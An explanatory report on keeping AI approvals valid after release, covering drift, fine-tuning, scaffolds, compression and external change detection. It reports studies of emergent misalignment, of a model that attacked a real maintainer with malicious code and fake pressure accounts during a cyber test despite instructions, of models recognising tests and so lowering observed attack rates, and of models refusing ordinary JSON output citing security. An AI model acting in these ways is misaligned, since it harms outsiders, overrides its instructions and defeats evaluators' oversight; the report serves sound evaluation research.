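# Continuous assurance of deployed AI models: keeping an approval valid after release

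## What a certificate covers and how a deployed system moves away from it

Continuous assurance means keeping the evidence for a claim about an AI system up to date after release, and acting when the evidence no longer supports the claim. The claim may be about safety (the system does not disclose private records) or performance (its answers are at least as accurate as the previous version's). Most developers test an AI system before release, and regulators, customers and the developers themselves rely on those tests when they approve it. After that, developers retrain the model, customers rewrite its instructions and connect it to other software, and users give it tasks the tests didn't cover. Makers of medical devices and operators of government computer systems faced similar problems long before AI companies did.

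A hypothetical hospital wants help answering the messages patients send to its clinics. It buys access to a large language model from another company, the provider. The hospital's software sends text to the model through an API (a programming interface) and receives a draft reply. The hospital adds a page of standing instructions and a search tool that fetches passages from the patient's record. The hospital's server, not the model, limits the search to the patient who wrote. A nurse reads every draft before sending it.

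Before launch, the hospital gathers five pieces of evidence. It obtains the provider's published safety tests. Its clinicians grade the assistant's drafts for 400 past messages. They also plant 60 messages that describe an emergency, and the assistant flags all 60 as urgent. Security staff try to make the search tool fetch another patient's record, and fail. Finally, the hospital slips faulty drafts into the nurses' queues and counts how many the nurses catch. In January, a safety committee approves the assistant.

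### What the January tests establish

Each of these is a snapshot evaluation, a test of one fixed version of a system, in one configuration, at one time. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, lists what a testable requirement has to state: the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. A result that lacks any of these is hard to use. For example, "The assistant flags emergencies" is too vague to count as evidence. A usable result would be "This version, with these instructions, flagged 60 of 60 planted emergencies in messages modelled on those of adult patients."

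Even flagging all 60 emergency messages in the test does not let the hospital rule out an assistant that misses one emergency in twenty. If the assistant misses a fraction p of emergencies, the chance that it flags all n in a test is (1 − p)^n. The upper end of the exact two-sided 95% interval is the p for which this chance is 2.5%, which is p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 6.0% for 60 messages. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for tying test evidence to deployment decisions, reaches the same bound for an invented customer-refund agent and shows that 25 trials without a failure would give an upper bound of 13.7%.

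The provider's tests bear even less directly on the hospital's question. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes four things that people tend to conflate: a model's benchmark answers, the output of a product that contains the model, the work after a human has reviewed it, and the consequences. Good evidence about two of these does not show how one leads to the other. Reynolds's example comes from legal research, where vendors advertised tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because of how they had built them. A later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. On this account, the hospital's own graded drafts replace the provider's benchmark scores for the hospital's purpose, rather than adding to them.

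Evaluation results can also carry a validity window. *Position* (2026) proposes that they stay valid for perhaps weeks if they come from crowd workers' ratings, months if they come from a controlled study, and indefinitely if they come from a formal proof. After expiry, a result counts as "uncertain, not disproved". The durations are illustrative. A score does not become invalid just because time passes, so a time limit is better understood as protection against changes that nobody noticed.

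### The model and the system around it

A model is a set of weights, the numbers that training produces. The deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards, serving software and users. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on June 9, describes two products with identical weights but different safeguards. Fable 5, the public one, has extra classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and divert those about cybersecurity or biology. In tests of skills such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers redirect such requests to that model. A single statement about the model's cyber abilities would therefore be wrong for one of the two products.

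Fable 5 is also more than one system. In Anthropic's own apps, a diverted request goes automatically to the older model, while the API by default blocks the request and gives a reason. Anthropic revised the card two days after publishing it, partly because the company had already changed how one of the safeguards behaved.

The system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, matters more to a customer like the hospital. Anthropic found that the new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and fixed most of this by updating the system prompt on its claude.ai website. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, likewise attributes better handling of harmful requests to the website's safety instructions. Anthropic reported the same for Claude Opus 5, compared with the API without a system prompt. A hospital that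 builds on the API writes its own system prompt, so it does not get those fixes, and safety results from the website do not describe how the model will respond to its patients.

The version tested can also differ from the version released. Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming for biological risk on an earlier Mythos 5 variant without harmlessness safeguards. It did not directly compare that variant with the final model, though it expected the two to have similar risk-relevant capabilities. Testing such a variant is useful because refusals can hide what a model can do, but applying the results to the released model then requires judgement. The Future of Life Institute (2025) records in its index whether a company ran its final safety tests on the version it released.

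### Who controls each route of change, and who can see it

*Weights.* A provider that hosts the model controls its weights. It may train a replacement or fine-tune the existing model (train it further on a smaller dataset). The customer sees a version name and whatever the provider chooses to announce. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies that use AI, warns that a system that passes today may fail tomorrow because the provider "quietly updated" the model, even if the customer changed nothing.

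*Instructions and safeguards* have two owners. The hospital writes its system prompt and can read every edit, but the provider runs the classifiers and may adjust them at any time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists one such adjustment, an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms. For a hospital whose patients write about infections, this improvement might also visibly change which drafts come back.

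The scaffold is the software around a model that lets it plan, call tools and work over many steps. The customer usually controls it, though it often connects to systems that belong to someone else, such as the vendor of the patient-record software. The provider controls the serving software. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists decoding (the procedure for choosing each next word), filters, caching and request routing among the parts of an assessed service. All of these can change while the weights, and possibly the version name, stay the same.

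Nobody controls the *users and environment*. Drift is the usual word for a change over time in a system's inputs, uses or performance, whether or not anyone altered the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes three sources of drift: the data changes, people adapt to the system's outputs, and people use the system in ways nobody planned. The deployer can see much of this in its own logs, but the provider, which knows nothing about the hospital's clinics, can see little of it.

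According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's internal teams can typically inspect everything, trusted auditors and regulators get partial access or sometimes more, and outside researchers and users can only send inputs and read outputs. The hospital has little access to the weights and the serving software, although it answers to its patients for the result. Reynolds concludes that neither developer nor deployer can check the whole chain alone. The deployer needs notice of changes to the model, safety layer, retrieval or API, and without that notice the claim should stay conditional. This rule is sensible but awkward, because many approvals would have to stay conditional permanently.

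### Systems that learn while in use

All of this assumes that a fixed version exists between changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the model ensures that the released version is the one that was tested. With continual learning, the model's weights update as people use it, so users get a series of versions that evaluators did not test. The essay gives a hypothetical example of a coding assistant whose users push back on refusals, often for legitimate reasons. The assistant learns that giving way pleases people, and its refusals weaken without any attack. Testing it continuously has a drawback, because it also learns from the tests.

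Some of what people call learning leaves the weights unchanged. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* distinguishes stored memories, agents that revise their own instructions, and updates to the weights. If the hospital's assistant saved nurses' corrections and looked them up later, its behaviour would change from day to day, but the hospital could read the saved corrections and delete a bad one. No method can remove an unwanted behaviour from the weights as reliably.

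In January 2026 the Oxford Martin initiative judged that continual learning had not reached frontier models at scale. Cursor, which makes coding software, has since adopted a partial form of it. It trains its Composer model on live interactions with users and produces a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, about every five hours. Each checkpoint is fixed and could be tested, but by the time a week-long evaluation finished, Cursor would have produced more than thirty newer ones. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that reinforcement-learning systems, which learn from rewards, should keep adapting after release because the world around them keeps changing, so there is pressure for more training after release. The Oxford Martin initiative suggests remedies, including a measurable limit on how far a model may move from its tested state before re-evaluation, but these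 are still undeveloped.

### Forms of approval

A *certificate* is an independent body's statement that a product met a standard. Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, certifies a named version in a defined configuration. *SoK* (2026), a study of how such evaluations fail, observes that when a vendor releases every week and the evaluation takes months, the certified version is long out of date before the certificate appears. An evaluator could instead certify the process that produces the versions, or only a stable core, leaving out the parts that change. According to *SoK*, each option gives up some of what a certificate now means, and neither is ready for use.

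*Market authorisation* is a regulator's permission to sell a product for a stated purpose, as with many medical devices. *Permission to operate* applies to one system in one organisation. In US federal agencies, a named official accepts the risk of running the system. FCW's *NIST updates monitoring authorization process* (2014) reported that agencies could move to "ongoing authorization" once they had a monitoring programme and that official agreed. The hospital committee's decision is of this kind. The fourth form is a *company's own release decision*. Anthropic says that, after evaluating Claude Sonnet 4.6, it chose to release the model with one of the sets of safeguards in its internal policy.

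A provider may properly test and approve a new version, yet undermine the hospital's approval of the old one by releasing it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, note that the United States has no general requirement for deployers to monitor systems against the conditions of their approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes writing those conditions into the certificate: the model version, the safety configuration, how users access the model, and a definition of material change, meaning a change large enough that the earlier evidence may no longer support the approval.

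### Continuous does not mean without pause

NIST (2011), the US standards institute, defined "continuous" for computer security as a frequency sufficient to support decisions based on risk. No serious proposal calls for rerunning every test all the time, which would be far too expensive. Srivastava describes continuous assurance as "a validity period, not a refresh rate", and combines scheduled reviews, live monitoring, periodic challenges to the safeguards, and reassessment when something changes.

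The last of these needs a rule for deciding which evidence a change affects. In Srivastava's scheme, each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and marks each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a retest, and a patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. Even a major change to a peripheral component requires only that confirmation. These are Srivastava's proposed defaults, which he has not tested on a real system. The idea gives roughly the following for the hospital's first year.

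| Change | Who makes it, and who knows | Evidence in doubt | Evidence that stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: a newer model replaces the old one | Provider; the hospital knows if it gets notice | Provider's tests, graded drafts, planted emergencies; perhaps the nurse test, since new errors may be harder to spot | Record-access test, because the hospital's server enforces the limit |
| May: new instructions ask for shorter, warmer replies | Hospital | Graded drafts, planted emergencies | Provider's tests of the model, record-access test |
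| July: the assistant gains a tool that books appointments | Hospital and the booking-software vendor | Record-access test; no evidence exists yet on wrong bookings | Graded drafts, once a clinician confirms that they still apply |
| September: cheaper serving software | Provider alone | Graded drafts, planted emergencies | Record-access test |
| November: the children's clinic starts using the assistant | Hospital; no software changes | Graded drafts, planted emergencies, nurse test, record-access test | Provider's tests, which never covered this use |

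The November row is the easiest to overlook because the system itself did not change. But the clinicians graded messages from adults, and the record-access test assumed that the person writing is the patient, whereas in a children's clinic it is usually a parent.

Under Srivastava's rules, evidence awaiting a retest may support the existing approval until a deadline, but not an expansion of what the system may do. In July, therefore, the hospital cannot add the booking tool until it has finished the retests from May. The scheme does not model the build-up of small patches, and Srivastava leaves it to each organisation to set a cumulative limit.

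September defeats the scheme altogether. The rules start from a recorded change, and the hospital has no change to record.

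## Experiments that change one part of a system and test it again

Even if the provider had announced the September change, someone at the hospital would still have had to decide which evidence it affected. In Srivastava's scheme, that decision depends on labels that people assign by judgement. Controlled comparisons can replace some of that judgement with measurement. Researchers test a system, change one component, hold the rest fixed and run the same tests again. They need to run each test several times because a model can give different answers to the same question. Ideally they also have a control, such as a second copy of the model trained the same way but on harmless data.

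### Fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that this can happen with small datasets, or with low-compute methods that train only a small add-on to the model. A hospital that fine-tunes its assistant on replies its nurses have approved should therefore rerun the refusal tests, even though the training data would give it no particular reason to think about refusals.

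Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on computer code with security flaws. Some answers contained advice that would have injured the user. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues define it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data, and that a general loss of ability does not explain. The definition excludes a model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice.

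In their own experiment, they trained eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) once on each of thirteen datasets. They compared each model before and after training on up to 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They dropped any item that matched the subject of the training data, such as a request for malware when the model had trained on insecure code. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the bad answers caused the effect, not fine-tuning itself. This doesn't overturn the 2023 result, because the controls' training data was more favourable than an ordinary customer's data.

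Models with nearly the same misalignment score, the single measure that most earlier studies report, could differ a great deal in which of the eight behaviours had worsened. This is the more useful finding for anyone planning a retest. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used other AI models to grade the answers, so the profile of any one model is less certain than the general pattern.

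In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), narrow fine-tuning led to misaligned answers in 27.7% of cases (95% interval 21.3% to 34.6%, over three training runs). Repeating the training while blocking a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity reduced the rate to zero. Blocking a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. Misaligned answers on one test rose from 0% to 40.7%, while the score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty. The stronger of two versions of this repair raised the honesty score to 79.4%, above its original level, but 24.2% of answers on the first test were still misaligned, so a developer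 who retested only honesty would have concluded that the repaired model was better than the original.

Developers may be able to predict where fine-tuning will do damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If that holds more widely, a developer could use it to choose which tests to rerun first. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards built in much earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning.

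### Scaffolds and tools

A customer can change what a system does without changing the model's weights, by changing the software around the model, called a scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered predictions before collecting the data and compared three scaffolds. One alternated between reasoning and acting, one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a full plan before using any tool. Five models from three companies attempted 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files, with three attempts at each question.

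Claude Opus 4.7's scores on the harder questions differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds. The gap falls to 14 points if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures instead of being left out. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points on the same questions. The strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Starace also reports that the simplest scaffold had a web browser where the others had a search function and a text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools.

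*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Three open-weight models attempted 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold mostly affected how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the models used. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another.

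The choice of benchmark probably accounts for much of this disagreement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far results from different scaffolds agree on which models are best, with 1 as full agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second figure is very imprecise (its interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577). A new scaffold could also change which tasks a model solved without raising the total. So even if the average grade on the hospital's 400 drafts stayed the same, some drafts that were good before might no longer be.

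Public leaderboards suggest larger effects, but they are weaker evidence. Different teams with different budgets built the scaffolds, so nobody can say which component made the difference. In *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), entries that used the same model in different scaffolds had a median spread of 15.6 points, against 5.4 points when a team resubmitted the same model and scaffold later. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports larger differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and one company's agent went from 80% to 100% after its developers cut its tools from fifteen to two.

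Small controlled tests can isolate the effect of one change, but they measure it imprecisely. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the scaffold setting and found that GPT-4o's score shifted by 0.267. The test had 15 tasks, so the shift amounts to four tasks, and chance alone could move the score by about two.

All of these studies measure ability rather than safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) concludes that safety benchmark scores from direct use of a model's API do not carry over to scaffolded use. One scaffold, which splits a task into pieces, sends each to the model separately and merges the answers, produced about one additional failure for every 14 cases. Starace describes the same research, by Gringras, as covering 62,808 observations of six models, and reports that the effects were small when the question format stayed constant. Much of the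 harm therefore seems to arise because the scaffold removes formatting that the model needs. This helps deployers, who can check what text reaches the model far more easily than why the model behaves as it does.

### Computing effort

The provider can also let the model work for longer without changing its weights or scaffold. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. All six used the same scaffold, and each made ten attempts at every task. In five of those attempts, the model received feedback on whether its answers were correct.

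The average gain beyond the usual budget was 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 11.7 points on FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark. Both gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems. The gains were 1.3 and 0.3 points on the two software benchmarks, and 0.3 points on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical conversations and so is closest to the hospital's use.

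A small gain from a larger token budget can mean that the usual budget was already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million to ten million tokens, but published tests of those tasks often allow several million already.

HealthBench also shows how the scoring rule can create a gain. When models could submit repeatedly and the researchers counted the best submission, scores were 14.2 points higher than for the first submission. But a patient receives only one reply, which may not be the best one, because the models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

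Raising the token budget has the largest effect on long cybersecurity tasks. UK AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

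Evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous therefore applies only up to the token budget the evaluators allowed. As tokens get cheaper, more users can afford to exceed that budget, so the evidence weakens even if nobody changes the system. Evidence that a model can do something stays valid for longer, provided that users get at least the test budget.

### New versions and compressed versions

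When a provider replaces a model, the average score usually goes up, but UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. These may include the tasks that an approval depends on.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) looked for such regressions from the customer's side. They wrote 25 prompts asking for three kinds of code: login functions, checks on user input, and output in a fixed format that other programs can read, such as JSON. They ran each prompt three to five times on seven Claude models and compared the results with requirements they had set in advance.

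Results were stable for the login and database functions but not for the JSON tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra fields. When a prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty, citing security concerns. A human reader might prefer the newer models' caution, but a program that expects a filled-in record would break.

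The study is exploratory, as its authors acknowledge. They ran the prompts by hand and set their pass marks by intuition. Five runs are also very few, since a model that fails one time in five will pass all five about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). The small number of runs matters most for their most striking observation, that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. They suspect that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure, but ordinary variation could produce the same result. They also used Claude's website, so a customer on the API might see different regressions. The study shows that a short list of requirements can expose problems that an average score hides, but it can't establish how common those problems are.

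The hospital's cheaper serving software in September may have relied on compression. Quantisation, one form of compression, stores a model's weights with less numerical precision so that it runs on less hardware. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with the originals. Accuracy often hardly changed, but some answers flipped from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Models with many flips also did worse at open-ended conversation.

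If wrong answers become right about as often as right ones become wrong, the average hides both changes. This can't happen on the hospital's emergency test, because the assistant flagged all 60 planted messages in January. Any changed answer would be a missed emergency. That makes it a good test to rerun after compression, and it takes little effort to run.

### Replays of a test that went wrong

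In July 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and set up fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published on October 23, reports that no real-world harm resulted.

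The institute then replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. Each model then resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

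Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they stopped and asked, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, once it had about four clarifications. Five of the six other models in this comparison showed a similar gap between answers and actions. A questionnaire about safe conduct therefore can't replace a test in which the system acts when deciding on an approval.

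A second experiment tested eight models on 100 simulated security exercises, with two to five runs of each. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The Anthropic models that came after Mythos 5 had far lower rates, with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

The lower rates may reflect a large improvement, but the newer models were also much more likely to write in their reasoning that the exercise might be a test of alignment (whether they behave as intended). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the lower rates to better alignment.

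Comparing the attack rates of two versions of a model is misleading if one recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose a model attacks in a fraction *a* of the runs it takes to be ordinary work, and never attacks when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction *q* of the test runs, evaluators will observe attacks in *a*(1 − *q*) of them. For two hypothetical versions that both have an *a* of 60%, evaluators would observe attacks in 58.8% of runs if the version recognises 2% of tests, and in 3% if it recognises 95%. The second version would look almost twenty times safer, but the two would behave alike in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

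Evaluators can't simply correct for this, because nobody observes *q* directly. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned alignment testing, but its reasoning had raised the idea in only 2% of runs. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test would therefore keep some in which it had recognised the test, and might leave few runs for a newer model. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI also found that every model in its sabotage tests could, when prompted, reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use.

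Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may attack more freely than it would if it thought they were real, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high.

Some low scores have other explanations. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more room. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, and mainly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of opening an account. Its score of zero depends on the tools it had, so a customer who gave it easier access to email and code-hosting accounts could not rely on that score.

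### How often such changes happen

These experiments measure the effects of a change, but not how often providers and customers make such changes or what share of them cause harm. The researchers picked their changes because they expected an effect. Domingues and colleagues chose datasets that induce misalignment. UK AISI modelled its exercises on an attack that had already occurred, so Mythos 5's 60% is not an estimate of how often the model attacks strangers in ordinary use.

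How often changes cause serious regressions matters a great deal. A hospital whose system changes 20 times a year can expect one serious regression every five years if 1% of changes cause one, and four every year if 20% do. Every result in this section is compatible with either rate. Rates can also differ sharply between tests and live use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models treated their surroundings as simulated in the company's internal traffic. In tests, GPT-6 Astra called its tool results fabricated in 89% of runs, although the two measures are not identical. Estimating how common harmful changes are requires records from systems in service.

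The experiments can help decide which tests to rerun. The last column below is a judgement about how their results apply to the hospital's evidence.

| Change | Measured effect | Old evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Weaker refusals in Qi's 2023 work; almost no broad misalignment in the controls of Domingues and colleagues | Record-access test; rerun refusal tests and graded drafts |
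| Fine-tuning on harmful or flawed data in one field | Misaligned answers on unrelated questions, at 27.7% and 40.7% in two experiments | Record-access test only |
| New scaffold or tools | From almost no effect on success to a gap of 28 points | Provider's tests of the model alone, as background; rerun tests of the whole task |
| Larger computing budget | Average gains of 0.3 to 12 points beyond usual budgets; cyber time horizon up from about 2 to 14 hours | Proof that the model can do a task; findings that it cannot, up to the tested budget |
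| New model version | Worse results on roughly 10–30% of tasks, according to UK AISI | The test questions, and the old scores as a baseline |
| Compression | Similar accuracy, with some individual answers flipped | Average grades, provisionally; rerun the planted emergencies |
| New version that recognises tests more often | Attack rates of 0–1%, against 60% for Mythos 5, with the cause unclear | Old scores as a record of the old version; they cannot establish that the new one is safer |

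## Tracking model services from outside for unannounced changes

The hospital can't inspect the provider's servers, but it can send the model the same input in August and September and check whether the replies differ more than usual.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the answers that the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to the same questions. OpenAI offered each version under its own date, so the researchers knew the versions were different. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many users took this as confirmation that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

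The fall in working code came from formatting. In June, GPT-4 put marks around its code that chat windows use for display, and the automatic judge rejected code that contained them. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor raised a similar objection to the result on prime numbers. The first version of the study had tested the models only on primes. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composites, they found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so a change in the default guess had looked like a loss of mathematical skill. They distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do, from its behaviour in response to a particular prompt.

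The 84% comes from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, so the objection doesn't fully refute it. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. More than half of the composites in Chen and colleagues' range are even.

The medical exam questions are closer to the hospital's use. GPT-4's score on them fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, some from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of opinion-survey questions changed between March and June, while two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% or 7.0% of questions, depending on the version.

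The cost of running large question sets often enough to catch a change adds up quickly. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Log-probability tracking

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the reply. A small change to the model can shift these values without changing the reply, so comparing them is a more sensitive test than comparing replies.

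They also fluctuate a little between identical requests, because each request shares hardware with other customers' requests and may go to a different machine. The method that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed therefore compares averages:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities that come with it. Do this N times (ten, in the controlled tests).
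2. Collect another N replies at a later date.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each set. The distance between the sets is S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|, where a_i and b_i are the two averages for token i and n is the number of tokens.
5. Pool all 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

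Suppose a service returned only two tokens, with average log probabilities of −0.40 and −1.20 in August and −0.70 and −1.00 in September. The distance would be (0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.25. If three of 1,000 random splits gave a distance that large, p would be 0.003, and the tester would conclude that the service had changed.

The prompt can be unrelated to medicine and to whatever the provider changed, because fine-tuning and compression typically affect all of a model's weights, which shifts the probabilities for almost any input.

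To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. They compared their method with two others. One is to repeatedly ask the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other is model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025. It collects 50-token answers to 25 prompts and checks whether answers from two services differ more than answers from the same service do. Accuracy in the table is the chance that a method gives an altered copy a higher distance than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

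| Method | Accuracy (95% interval) | Smallest share of weights removed that it caught reliably | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 1 in 1,024, or fewer | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 1 in 2 | $146 |

The costs are for one round of prompts an hour at the 2025 prices for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. At that rate, collecting ten replies takes ten hours. The accuracy intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the main advantages of log-probability tracking are its lower cost and its sensitivity to small changes.

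All three methods had trouble detecting fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on. This changes the weights much less than full fine-tuning does, but it can still weaken a model's refusals.

### How often hosted models change

The same team then checked 189 endpoints at ten companies every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model at one company's address. The team compared each 24-hour window with the next and recorded a change only if the distance between them was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The threshold has to be strict because hourly tests at the usual 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a service that never changed.

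They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints run by seven companies. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable, since anyone can download a fixed copy. Part of the reason is that most of the endpoints served such models, but the rate of change was also higher. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year, while the other seven companies, which mostly host open-weight models, had about 1.1.

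The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, which gives a rough idea of how often a hospital might face a change like September's. It doesn't measure how many of the changes did harm. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they tracked those for only 6.9 endpoint-years, so the true rate could still be about one change per endpoint every two years.

Nobody has confirmed any of the 37 apparent changes. The researchers asked some of the companies about the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The true number could also be higher, because the threshold excludes small changes and might miss a new version that a company phases in over several days.

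### Services that return only text

Many services don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models from many companies, only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that answered a test request returned them. Companies can also block one-token requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter.

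*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from the output text alone. Most services let customers set a temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token. For an ordinary prompt, a small change to the model leaves the same token most likely, so the text stays the same.

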